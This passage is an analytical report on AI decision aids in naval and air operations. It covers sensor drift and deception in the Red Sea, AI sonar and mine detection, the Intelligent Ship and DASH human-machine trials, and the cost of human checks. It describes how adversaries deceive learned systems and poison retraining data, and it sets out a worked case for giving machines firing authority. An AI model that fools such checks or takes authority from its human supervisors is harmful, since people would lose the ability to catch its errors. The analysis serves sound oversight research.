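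Overall accuracy hardly changes, because nearly all contacts are harmless and the software still sorts those well. An admiral who received only that figure each month would see it fall by half a percentage point.

If the crew checks its alerts and records the results, it has one clue to the change, because the share of alerts that are correct falls by almost half. The natural reaction is to take alerts less seriously, but the crew may then dismiss the four that are still correct. The bigger problem is the 976 contacts with no alert. The chance that any one of them is hostile has risen from about 1 in 970 to about 1 in 160, and nothing on the screen shows the increase.

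### Weather, new tactics and deception

Some changes have nothing to do with an opponent. A ship sails into waters where the air bends radar waves differently, a storm roughens the sea, or the fishing season opens. These changes usually affect harmless contacts too, so false alerts may jump, which gives the crew a fair chance of noticing. They are still hard to prepare for. Jatho and Kroll report that engineers can train a model to match or beat people on one kind of image distortion, such as rain on a lens, without making it any better at the others.

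New tactics are harder to see. An opponent who watches which weapons get through will use more of them, even without knowing anything about the ship's software. This trial and error mainly changes the hostile contacts, as in the example, while everything else on the screen stays the same.

Deception is an attempt to make sensors, software or people report something false. A decoy imitates a target. A false position signal makes a ship appear to be where it isn't, which can work because merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and receivers display whatever the broadcast contains. Jatho and Kroll compare deception of learned systems to camouflage, which armies have used for centuries. Learned systems are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed specifically to confuse a model. Some researchers whom Jatho and Kroll cite suspect that this weakness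 is unavoidable with these methods.

How long a fix lasts depends partly on what caused the change. A radar setting that suits summer air over the Red Sea should still work next summer, but one that suits last month's drones works only until the opponent flies them differently. Deception also makes the ship's own records suspect, because the opponent supplied part of them. A watch officer may not know which problem the ship has, since weather, low-flying drones or deliberate interference could each explain a run of lost radar tracks.

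### Adjusting Aegis in the Red Sea

During the long Houthi campaign against shipping, the US Navy faced an opponent that kept changing how it attacked. In *Status of the Force Address as delivered*, McLane (2025), the vice admiral in charge of the Navy's surface ships, divided the campaign into phases. From October 2023, the Houthis mostly fired cheap drones and cruise missiles at irregular intervals. From late January 2024, they added anti-ship ballistic missiles and drones that roamed an assigned area looking for a target. In November 2024, the destroyer USS Spruance faced three ballistic missiles on unusually low paths, three cruise missiles and seven drones in one attack.

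Captain Marvin Scott, who led the air wing on the carrier Eisenhower, said the biggest surprise was how quickly the Houthis improved on their earlier efforts, according to Janes' *US Navy officials note Houthi ability to adapt tactics*.

The Navy responded by shortening the time it takes to learn from a fight. According to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, Admiral James Kilby recalled that as a young officer he mailed Aegis tapes away and waited months for the analysis, by which time the crew had generally forgotten the details. The first Red Sea engagement took about 40 days to analyse, but by January 2025 the usual time was 48 hours.

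Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) describes what happens after an engagement. The crew sends its radar and combat-system data ashore with a "storyboard" of what it believes happened. Analysts compare the two, then tell the ship what the opponent did differently and which tactics or settings to change. Engineers look for possible software fixes, and instructors add the new attacks to the exercises that the next ships complete before they leave. McLane told an audience that included TWZ that people sometimes only think they remember what happened, so the storyboard alone would not be enough.

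Much of the adjustment was in how crews used equipment they already had. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose center led the work, told Navy Times that the Red Sea is one of the hardest places in the world for radar, and that the lessons included basics such as how to set up the ship's main radar. Crews also tuned their systems to this opponent by concentrating on certain speeds rather than on the missiles China or Russia might fire. Fabey reports in *Radar and tactics modifications help USN forces counter Houthi unmanned threats* that scientists in the United States refined equipment settings for ships and aircraft in the area.

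A crew tuned to look harder for slow drones presumably gives something else less attention. That setting becomes a disadvantage if the opponent switches to a faster weapon, roughly as the Houthis did when they added ballistic missiles.

The Navy could send ships new advice much faster than new software. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that shore analysts helped the destroyer USS Stockdale adjust its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it entered danger, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). Software fixes took between two weeks and three months, an Aegis programme officer said in Aviation Week's *MDA, US Navy rapidly updating Aegis following Middle East attacks* (2024). The Navy used the feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's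 *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). At that rate, a crew waiting three months for a software fix could see about 11 rounds of new lessons before the fix arrived. Until then, sailors had to compensate by changing radar settings and tactics, which they could do only if they understood the system well enough to change it safely.

McLane said that specialists sometimes flew out to a ship to make sure the crew had loaded a software update correctly.

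Marks claimed that the software changes brought "a significant increase in capability" but gave no details, for security reasons. None of these officials gave detection or false-alarm rates from before and after an update. McLane said that ships fired about two rounds for each incoming missile, in line with the Second World War, but that figure measures ammunition use. By Cooper's count, the Houthis attacked American warships 170 times in 15 months, and the ships survived every attack. Good software may have helped, as may plentiful interceptors, skilled crews and poor Houthi aim. The Gettysburg shot down an American jet during the same campaign, even though the Navy was learning quickly about the enemy.

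The loop can also miss a drone that nobody detected and that hit nothing, because storyboards describe only engagements. Analysts could search the ship's raw recordings for such a drone, but they would first need a reason to look.

Navy officials say the cycle has become shorter still in the war with Iran. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, Taylor (2026) quotes Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat-system programmes, as saying that automated testing lets his office quickly judge whether an update is ready for a deployed ship. His main example was defence against drones, again without figures.

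### AI sonar at RIMPAC

The Aegis team could often find a setting or rule to change. A learned system has no such setting or rule, so its engineers have to retrain it. At the July 2026 Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large multinational exercise near Hawaii, the Navy tried a sonar aid designed for quick retraining.

Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating buoys with underwater microphones, and Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software monitored the sound and helped the crews identify what they heard (Lockheed Martin, 2026). One crew could follow eight buoys at once, twice as many as with older equipment. When the helicopters picked up a new target, operators on the ground labelled the sound, retrained the model on it and sent a small update back over an encrypted link. Each round of retraining took under five minutes.

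The only measured result comes from an earlier trial. Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* quotes Lockheed engineer Richard Whitfield, who said SensorMAX cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection of a standard training target, compared with the five or so the company had expected. Whitfield believes the system is ready for real operations, but Navy officials are not discussing immediate plans for it.

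The saving is hard to judge without knowing how long detection took before, since cutting seven and a half minutes from ten would be remarkable, but cutting them from an hour would be fairly modest. A detector can also find a submarine sooner just by being more sensitive, which raises more false alarms. Lockheed claims in its release that the exercise proved the system faster and more effective than traditional methods, but neither the release nor Military Times' *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) includes detection or false-alarm rates.

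The training target is a bigger limitation here. A standard target makes a standard sound, so the trial shows how fast the system detects something its makers could prepare for. The RIMPAC missions came closer to the real problem, but to show that the system copes with a change of pattern, the Navy would have to test it against a submarine whose crew was trying to sound unfamiliar, both before and after retraining.

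The five-minute cycle depends on the label being right. After an exercise, the organisers can tell the operator where the submarine was, but in a war the ground operator has to decide from the sound alone, or from whatever else the fleet has detected. A sonar operator who misjudges a sound at one console makes one mistake, but one who mislabels a sound during retraining passes the mistake to every helicopter that receives the update. The crews will see it as the machine's judgement rather than a colleague's guess.

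Quick retraining can also make a model worse at sounds it used to recognise, because learning new sounds changes the internal numbers it uses for both. Engineers guard against this by testing each new version on old recordings before releasing it. Lockheed's description of its advertised five-minute cycle lists capturing, labelling, retraining and deploying, but not this test, so a safe update may take longer.

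### Finding mines in the Strait of Hormuz

Searching for mines is just as exposed to distribution shift, even though mines don't manoeuvre. A detector that works well over one seabed may work poorly over another with different rocks, silt and wreckage, and the opponent may have laid a type of mine that nobody has recorded.

The US Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). Domino supplies the software behind Project AMMO, a Navy programme that trains underwater drones to recognise mines. The software combines several kinds of data, including visual images and side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed from echoes on either side of the vehicle. The Navy can use it to track how each detection model performs in the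 field, find its failures and send out corrections.

Domino says that updating a model to recognise a new mine used to take up to six months and now takes days. Its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said the Navy could prepare drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic for Iranian mines in a week rather than a year. Both the seabed and the mines would be new, and a good update would need examples of each. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. Faster updates are useful, but the report gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so it does not show how many mines an updated model finds.

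The software's false alarms are easier to monitor than the mines it misses. If it flags a rock, a diver or a camera can check and record the false alarm. A missed mine prompts no check, so the Navy learns of it only if another search finds the mine or a ship sets it off. A model's record can therefore look better than its performance, and officers may take an empty display to mean that the channel is safe.

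A second invented example shows why repeated searches are not enough. Suppose a channel contains 20 mines and a drone finds 90 percent of them, leaving two. If a second pass had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each remaining mine, it would leave an average of 0.2. But if the drone missed those two because its model never learned to recognize that type, a second pass with the same model will probably find nothing, even though both mines are still there. The crew would learn more from a pass with a different kind of sensor, or from having a person examine a sample of the images.

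The Navy is also buying more Lionfish underwater drones for mine detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. More vehicles will cover the seabed faster, but if they all run the same model, they will miss the same kinds of mines.

### Independent sensors

The oldest defence against deception is to check a contact with a different kind of sensor. If a false position signal puts a ship on the chart, radar shows empty water there. A decoy that imitates a target on radar may look wrong to a camera.

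Suppose the ship in the first example adds a second sensor that finds 70 percent of hostile contacts, whatever their profile, and also flags 2 percent of harmless ones. If the two sensors fail independently, the number of missed hostile contacts falls from six to about two, but false alerts roughly double, from 20 to about 39. If the opponent's change affects both sensors, the improvement shrinks and may disappear, while the extra false alerts remain.

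Jatho and Kroll doubt that feeding more sensors into one AI system will solve the problem. More sensors give an opponent more to imitate, but also more places to interfere, and they argue the possible deceptions multiply faster than the valid inputs. They also expect more automation bias, because an operator who knows the software has combined a dozen sources will feel less entitled to disagree with it. This is a good reason to keep at least one sensor's picture separate, so that the operator sees a disagreement before the software averages it out.

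### Watching for drift

Drift monitoring compares the data a system receives now with the data it was trained on. A program might track the speeds, heights or sound frequencies of recent contacts and alert someone when they move outside the range in the training data. This doesn't require information about which contacts were hostile, so the program can give a warning before anyone has confirmed that the system missed a hostile contact.

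The monitor works best for natural changes that affect many contacts. In the invented example, only 10 contacts in 1,000 change their behaviour, which may barely shift the averages. If the monitor were sensitive enough to detect such a small change, it would also react to every busy weekend. It may miss successful deception entirely, because a good imitation looks like ordinary behaviour.

A more direct check is to have people examine some of the contacts that the software did not flag. If the crew in the example picked 50 of the 976 at random, it would have about a 27 percent chance of including at least one of the six missed hostile contacts. A single check is a lot of work for a poor chance of finding one, but the chance grows if ships repeat the check every week and pool the results. An analyst ashore can do this better than the watch because the analyst has hours rather than seconds.

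A navy can also run two versions of its software side by side. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes an Aegis "virtual twin" that receives the ship's live sensor data and runs new code in the background while the old code stays in control. If the two versions disagree about a contact, it deserves a second look. They may agree only because their makers used the same data. The group says there is no public information on how much ships in the Red Sea used the twin.

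### Learning from ships' own data

A drift alarm is of little use unless someone can update the system. In February 2026 Navy Secretary John Phelan announced that the Navy was deploying the Data Edge Collection Kit, which lets ships collect operational data to retrain AI models while under way. He said it would turn ships into "learning systems, not static platforms", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026). Phelan gave no results, but the idea is sound, because a ship in the Red Sea records the conditions there better than any laboratory can imitate them.

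The labels are again the problem. Suppose the ship in the first example stores its week of contacts and uses the software's decisions as labels wherever nobody checked. Of the ten contacts with the new hostile profile, the record lists four as hostile and six as harmless. A model retrained on that record learns that the new profile is usually harmless. Its detection rate could fall below 40 percent, but it would still score well when tested on the same data because its outputs would match the wrong labels.

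That can happen by accident. An opponent who knows that ships learn from what they record can also try to influence the record, and a navy that updates quickly will absorb the result quickly. Several precautions help:

- People confirm the labels on hostile and doubtful contacts, using information from outside the system.
- Engineers keep a protected set of older, well-checked data and reject any new version that does worse on it.
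- Each model carries a list of the data behind it, so that engineers can remove a suspect batch.
- Ships keep the previous version and can go back to it.

All of these take time, which retraining in five minutes or a few days is meant to save. If no one ever learns what a contact was, none of them can supply the answer, and careful records only preserve a guess. A service with few experienced analysts will therefore probably get less out of a kit like this than the hardware allows.

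### Practising against people who adapt

In a scripted exercise, the script sets when and how the attackers come, so a crew can do well by learning it. *5 Naval Capability Demonstrations at RIMPAC 2026* (Collins, 2026) describes an unscripted phase in which opposing forces reacted to each other. An adaptive opponent can find out what a ship's software ignores and exploit it. Exercise organisers also know what every contact really is, so they can count misses as well as false alarms.

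The opponents in an exercise are usually colleagues or allies. They know the same tactics, have similar equipment and must follow safety rules, so they may surprise a crew less than an enemy would. Exercises based on recent combat can also leave crews unprepared for surprises. The Navy's "Red Sea Syllabus", which TWZ describes as regularly updated, prepares crews for the attacks that the last ships faced. That is clearly better than preparing for generic attacks, but the Houthis were also changing how they attacked. A crew that has practised only the latest pattern may be quicker to mistake a different attack for it.

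Jatho and Kroll want navies to test people and machines as one system, because those that score well separately may not score well together. By that standard, an exercise should record what the software flagged, what the operator believed, and whether the operator found any contacts the software missed.

### Asking what would look different

Operators can learn to ask what would look different if a machine's answer were wrong. Suppose sonar software labels a sound as a merchant ship. If it were a submarine, radar would show no ship in that direction, so the operator checks the radar. A ship on the screen supports the label, though it does not rule out a submarine nearby. If the screen shows no ship there, the operator has good reason to doubt the label.

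Sometimes the display looks the same even when the machine is missing a threat. If a mine detector can't detect a new type of mine, its display stays empty whether or not those mines are present, so an empty display is no evidence that they are absent. An operator who understands this knows to look for information from other sources instead of growing more confident with each quiet hour.

The Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education* quotes an officer who remembered engagements in an earlier war that did not go as the crew expected and left them asking what was going on. A sailor in the Red Sea could have asked the same question about the opponent. A failed prediction is often the first sign that an opponent has changed its pattern, provided that someone said the prediction aloud.

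The question helps only operators who know how the system works, because others can't say what its failure would look like. It also takes too long to work through from scratch for each missile when a crew has 82 seconds, or to ask about each of 976 unflagged contacts. Crews can do most of the thinking at the start of a watch by agreeing which kinds of contact the software is likely to miss that day and which other sensor would show them. They will still face surprises, as Patriot crews did after their retraining.

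Sam Tangredi, a professor at the Naval War College, told Defense One that a good captain expects advanced technology to fail when it is needed, and has already worked out how to manoeuvre the ship when it does. That preparation helps with failures the crew can see, such as a missile that does not leave its launcher. But if a detector misses six contacts in ten without any sign of a fault, the crew has to notice the failure before it can use its plan.

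## British and American trials of machine advice at speed

The usual argument for military AI is that it saves time, but a crew needs time to catch a machine's mistakes. British and American researchers have run two sets of trials in which machines gave advice and people made the decisions. The British first put software aboard warships, then tested a larger set of programs in a simulated operations room (the British term for a combat information center). The US Air Force timed planning crews with and without machine-generated options.

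### Two aids against live missiles

In May 2021 the Royal Navy used AI at sea for the first time, on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster during Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland and Norway. Some of the live targets skimmed the sea at twice the speed of sound, leaving a ship about 41 seconds to react after first detecting them.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* describes two programs that worked alongside the ships' existing radar and combat systems. Startle, made by Roke, sent alerts and recommendations to the sailors who monitor air tracks. Sycoiea, made by CGI, assessed which tracks were threats and recommended a weapon against each.

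Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2 Summary Information to Support Phase 3 Proposals*, write that the operator can accept or veto Sycoiea's recommendations, depending on the automation mode. These modes put a person in the loop and on the loop, respectively.

The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) claims that the software helped teams identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator could. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used it on the Lancaster, said he had identified threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". Neither official release gives a time, a number of attempts or a false-alarm rate. The Navy published its claim on 29 May, several days before the exercise ended, so the claim was probably a first impression.

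A crew in a live-fire exercise also knows that missiles are coming. The exercise is therefore a reasonable test of how soon software flags a real missile, but a poor test of whether it would wrongly flag a returning friendly jet. If one sailor identifies a threat before the others in the room, they still have to decide whether he is right.

### A ship with many software agents

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, ran the Intelligent Ship project to find out what would happen when many such programs worked together. In the first of three phases, companies built software agents, each handling one part of running a warship, and a network to connect them. The second phase tested the combined system with naval officers, and the third redesigned it around the people, for air defence only. Tate and Cooke write in *Human Autonomy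 Teaming in Naval C2* that the project deliberately did not try to show that a ship could sail with fewer people.

For the second phase, companies developed ten agents, and Dstl added Sycoiea from another programme. These were the main ones:

| Agent | What it did |
|---|---|
| KNOT | Turned written naval orders into a form other agents could search, and drafted new orders and status reports |
| GALILEO | Broke a mission into tasks and assigned them to agents |
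| AFPO | Predicted where other vessels and aircraft would go, tested plans against the predictions, and proposed a new plan if events drifted from the mission's aim |
| TACNAV | Planned courses that obeyed the collision rules and met naval needs, such as a clear line of fire |
| ACE | Managed engines and power, for example to save fuel or keep the ship quiet |
| Red Mirror | Predicted what the opponent would do next |
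| Sycoiea | Judged threats and recommended responses |
| IBIS | Ranked repairs after damage and estimated how long they would take |
| CIAO | Weighed conflicting advice from other agents |

Some of these depended on strong assumptions. When Red Mirror searched for a submarine, it assumed that the submarine had already detected the ship and was passing through, shadowing the ship, attacking it or withdrawing. If the submarine's captain had not noticed the ship, or was trying something else, Red Mirror's prediction would be unreliable.

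Dstl's military advisers, all serving Royal Navy officers, played five roles: commanding officer, air warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. Each used one to three agents. In the scenario, an opponent was blockading a busy strait, represented by the English Channel. The ship went ahead of a carrier group to gather information, and the officers had to deal with a submarine, an air attack and damage to the ship.

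### When the agents disagree

Agents with different jobs will sometimes give conflicting advice. Sycoiea might recommend a turn that gives a weapon a clear shot, while TACNAV advises against the turn because a merchant ship is in the way. ACE might report that the engines can't deliver the necessary power in time. If these arrive as separate messages, an officer has to work out a compromise in the middle of an attack.

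CIAO was meant to settle such conflicts first. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good choices and penalties for bad ones. A display called IRIS showed officers CIAO's attempt to reconcile Sycoiea and TACNAV. Dstl could only test this to a limited extent, because IRIS arrived late and most areas of the ship's work had only one agent, which left nothing to compare.

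In the third phase, the team designed several layers of arbitration. One program might choose between two navigation agents, and another might then rank plans for the whole ship according to limits such as available power. The team considered fixed rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods, which update an initial estimate as evidence comes in. It matched these methods to decisions by speed, complexity and how much explanation an officer would need.

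Arbitration saves the officer work, but it can also hide a warning. If two agents produce conflicting plans, at least one of them may be based on a wrong assessment of the situation. If software resolves the conflict before displaying a plan, the officer sees no sign that there was one. Showing the rejected plan as well, with a line on why it was rejected, would keep that evidence and add only a few seconds of reading.

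The third-phase team also worked out how authority might move between people and machines. It defined three levels (full automation, augmentation and decision support), with the choice among them depending on the time available, the risk and the complexity of the decision. It then searched a difficult air-defence scenario for "hot-spots", moments when a decision would be especially complex or urgent.

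Tate and Cooke compare the problem of changing the level during a fight to driver-assistance systems in cars, where drivers must always know what they are responsible for and stay aware enough to take over. They want a clear policy on when the level changes, and they suggest that operators sometimes take manual control in peacetime to keep up their skills. They also propose another program to distribute tasks and keep each person's trust at the right level. That might reduce a watch officer's load, but someone would also have to notice the program's mistakes.

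### Less hurried but less aware

Dstl's final evaluation compared two arrangements. In one, each agent advised its own officer, and people passed information between the agents. In the other, the agents exchanged information directly over the network. The team made five runs through parts of the scenario. After each part, the officers filled in questionnaires about their workload, situational awareness and trust in the system.

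Tate, Purvis and colleagues report in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that officers felt less rushed when the agents were networked, especially during air defence and damage control. The work may also have taken less mental effort. But while planning the mission, travelling to the area and dealing with the opponent's probes, the officers rated their own awareness lower, and their trust fell too.

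One explanation is that officers understand a plan less well when they don't work it out themselves. The order of the runs may also have mattered. The officers used the networked arrangement first, so they knew the scenario better by the time they used the separate agents, which could have raised their awareness. The order is less likely to explain the finding about time pressure, because practice should have made the later runs feel easier, yet the officers felt less hurried in the earlier, networked ones.

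Both results are tentative. Dstl had few officers, little time to train them and no chance to swap their roles. It did not use today's Royal Navy teams as a baseline, because those teams had years of practice on mature equipment, while the new agents were barely finished. The evaluation therefore can't show whether a crew with these agents would decide faster or better than an existing crew.

In the first two evaluations, the officers kept talking to one another to check that the software was doing its tasks, since many processes gave little confirmation. CGI built a monitoring display in response, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final evaluation. Tate and Cooke add that trust and awareness suffered when officers could not tell whether an agent had no plan to offer or was still calculating. Waiting ten seconds for a plan that never comes would use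 a quarter of the time available against a supersonic missile.

The officers generally talked less when the agents were networked. A quieter room could be an advantage, given that the voice circuit on the Vincennes became overloaded. But speech also lets a colleague overhear a mistake and object, the kind of backup that failed on the Gettysburg. The questionnaires can't show which effect was stronger, because they recorded how officers felt, not how many errors the officers caught.

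Dstl also applied Red Mirror's method to its own ship, in a version called Blue Mirror. Using only what an opponent could see, Blue Mirror predicted the ship's changes of course with 50 to 90 percent accuracy, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. The predictions worked partly because collision rules make safe navigation predictable. Officers can supervise a predictable machine more easily, but an enemy can also anticipate it.

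The UK government planned for operators to evaluate the redesigned system in simulation during the third phase. Tate and Cooke's end-of-project paper presents the designs and lessons but no results from operators. It also reports that the project's experiments did not use realistic data, so nobody knows how the agents would perform with the faulty or missing reports common on a real ship.

### The DASH experiments

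The US Air Force held the first Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. In the sprints, which usually last two weeks, software developers work beside the battle managers who will use their tools. The second and third experiments each had seven development teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory. Official accounts do not give the number of operators who took part.

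The task in DASH 2, held in summer 2025, was to choose the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Developers first watched crews do this without help and then built tools for them. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the experiment, gave a fuller comparison in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

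In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had a harder task. They had to plan whole courses of action, such as a long-range attack with its refuelling and electronic support, or moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
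| Time for the machine | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Number of options | 3 from people, 10 from the machine | No comparison given |
| Share judged workable | Machines about level with people; 70 percent in one case | People 48 percent; best machine 97 percent |

The DASH 2 figures are not very consistent. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, spoke of recommendations 16 times faster, according to Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. The machine produced about three times as many options by Claude's figures, but 30 times as many according to the Air Force's official account. According to that account, two companies also each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The speakers may have been describing different tools or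 counting in different ways. The machines were clearly much faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

Claude acknowledged flaws in the options. For example, the software had matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, which can block the weapon's view. He thought two weeks was too short to build in enough checks, and expected people to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. The Air Force said changing one algorithm would have raised the score from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

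Its successor, DASH 3, did not fully retest that weakness because the simulation could not include weather properly. Organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) during the experiment.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The DASH 3 result is the most impressive in either country's trials, but it compares the best machine with typical human performance. If luck affects the scores at all, the best of several tools will usually do worse in a repeat test. Henley doesn't give the machines' average score, which would be a fairer guide to how well a tool the Air Force might buy would perform.

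Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, so the human score of 48 percent shows how people performed on unfamiliar work. To find out how much of the gap training could close, the Air Force would need to test a crew that had practised such problems for as long as the developers had worked on them.

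The Air Force hosted the experiments, supplied one of the development teams and published the results. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected data on the operators in DASH 2 and was a partner in DASH 3. Neither official account names who judged whether a plan was workable, states whether those judges knew which plans came from machines, or mentions a check by an outside body. The scores may still be right, but judges who knew a plan's source could have favoured the side they expected to win.

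Workable plans were not always complete. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. If so, the minute the machine took to produce a plan does not include the time a person spent finishing it.

In 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, called MASH, which combined tools from the first three sprints. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports that Space Force operators took part and four allied nations observed to learn about the system, which is different from auditing its scores. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported faster decisions but gave no figures. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that after another sprint that September, the Air Force's research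 lead for DASH said workload data supported the view that air and space operators face similar problems.

### The case for giving machines more authority

A headquarters can take 19 minutes to make a plan, but a ship under missile attack has much less time. The argument for letting the machine act is strongest on the ship, because waiting for a person delays the response even when the person eventually agrees.

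The added risk from a human check can be estimated with invented figures. Suppose software labels contacts as missiles, and a human check leaves the ship no time to fire a second pair of interceptors. At the hit rate in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, one pair lets 9 percent of missiles through and two pairs let through less than 1 percent. Checking therefore lets about eight more missiles in every 100 reach the ship. Suppose the check also saves half of the friendly aircraft that the software has mislabelled.

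- If 1 contact in 100 is friendly, checking saves half an aircraft on average and lets about eight more missiles through.
- If 14 in 100 are friendly, it saves seven aircraft and lets about seven more missiles through.
- If 30 in 100 are friendly, it saves 15 aircraft and lets about six more missiles through.

A missile that hits a destroyer can kill many more people than a fighter carries. If a navy counts each missile hit as ten times worse than a lost aircraft, checking is worthwhile only once about 62 in 100 contacts are friendly. By that standard, automatic fire would have been the better policy even at Patriot's rate in Iraq, where two of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

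The DASH scores seem to strengthen this case. If crews produce workable plans less than half the time and a machine does so 97 percent of the time, an officer who replaces the machine's plan with a new one will usually make things worse. Opponents can automate as well, and a target may move while a force waits for approval.

But the calculation depends on the share of friendly contacts, which a ship under attack often doesn't know. Among contacts close to the water and far from any airfield, the share may be near zero. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, with jets returning and IFF failing, it could have been very high. In the invented example for that case, 75 of every 100 silent contacts were friendly, enough to favour checking even with the heavier penalty for a missile hit. Someone has to notice that conditions have changed before choosing the mode, and an officer can do that without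 examining each track.

The DASH comparison also tested people only on writing plans, not on checking them. A crew that would struggle to plan an attack in 19 minutes might still quickly see that a machine's plan doesn't account for the cloud. Planning scores alone can't show whether the crew would catch that error.

A middle option between approval and full automation is for software to assign a weapon and point the guidance radar while an officer checks the track. A person would still have to authorize the launch, but the delay would be shorter. This works only if the crew knows exactly which command fires the weapon. In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, an order that the tactical director meant as preparation resulted in a missile launch.

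### What checking costs

A fast recommendation saves time only if generating and checking it takes less time than doing the work by hand. In DASH 2, people took 16 minutes to produce three options, while the machine took eight seconds to produce ten. The machine therefore saves time only if checking its options takes less than 15 minutes and 52 seconds.

| What the officer checks | Longest time per option before the machine saves nothing |
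|---|---|
| 1 option | Almost 16 minutes |
| All 10 options | About 95 seconds |
| 300 options, at the rate of 6,000 an hour for 20 problems | Under 3 seconds |

Checking whether a weapon suits the weather might take ten seconds if the display shows both. Checking the fuel, tanker timing and route of a long attack could take many minutes, because the officer has to rebuild part of the plan. Asking for more options can therefore slow a staff down, or make it look faster if the officers give up checking most of them.

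An officer with ten plans and little time may take the one at the top. Collins reports that two of the DASH 2 systems ranked their recommendations, which encouraged this. In Siegel's *In the Seat*, Ohlund described the aim as a "menu of decisions" for the right commander. A good ranking saves time, but software that doesn't account for cloud when it matches weapons to targets probably won't account for it when it ranks the plans either, so it may put a flawed plan first.

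The extra options on a long list help only if the officer can tell good ones from bad. The usual defence of such a list is that it almost certainly contains something good. If each of ten options has an independent 70 percent chance of being workable, the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million, but an officer who takes the first one still has a 30 percent chance of choosing badly. The real chance that all ten fail is also likely to be higher, because options from one program often share its faults.

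*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an AI's authority rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty. More authority also means more supervision, because people have to review the AI's actions and ask it to explain them. Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. Trust and authority grew during the first half-hour, then trust collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the AI's role.

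The starting values show how this can happen. The rate at which authority changes is

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

With trust at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, the awareness and uncertainty terms cancel out. Trust alone then raises authority at a rate of 0.18, even though the person and the machine share little understanding of the situation. The researchers chose these numbers, so the simulation shows what follows from their assumptions, not how real staffs behave.

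### What the trials measured

The published results from the two countries cover different parts of the problem.

| Trial | What its published results cover | Time spent checking | Machine errors people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle and Sycoiea, 2021 | A claim of greater speed, without figures | Not reported | Not reported |
| Intelligent Ship, second phase | Workload, awareness, trust and communication | Not reported | Not reported |
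| DASH 2 | Speed, number of options and share workable | Not reported | Not reported |
| DASH 3 | Speed and share workable | Not reported | Not reported |

In DASH, the Air Force measured the quality of plans as well as how quickly they were produced. Dstl studied the effect on the officers, who felt less rushed but knew less about what was going on. The same tool could produce both results. An officer who receives a complete plan in under a minute has had no chance to learn why the alternatives were worse, and that knowledge is useful when the plan starts to fail.

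Trust ratings do not show whether operators can detect a tool's errors. Operators in DASH 3 trusted the tools more as the experiment went on, which the Air Force presents as progress. That is true if the tools deserved the trust, but operators who had stopped looking for mistakes would also report more trust. The War Zone describes an earlier test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. His distrust is also hard to judge without knowing whether the assistant was about to make a mistake.

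Organisers could directly measure how well operators check the machine's plans by planting errors in some of them, then recording how long operators take to approve each plan and how many errors they find. Putting the faulty plan first in half the trials would show whether operators were choosing by position. The trials would need realistic time pressure, because operators who would find an error in ten minutes may miss it in 30 seconds.

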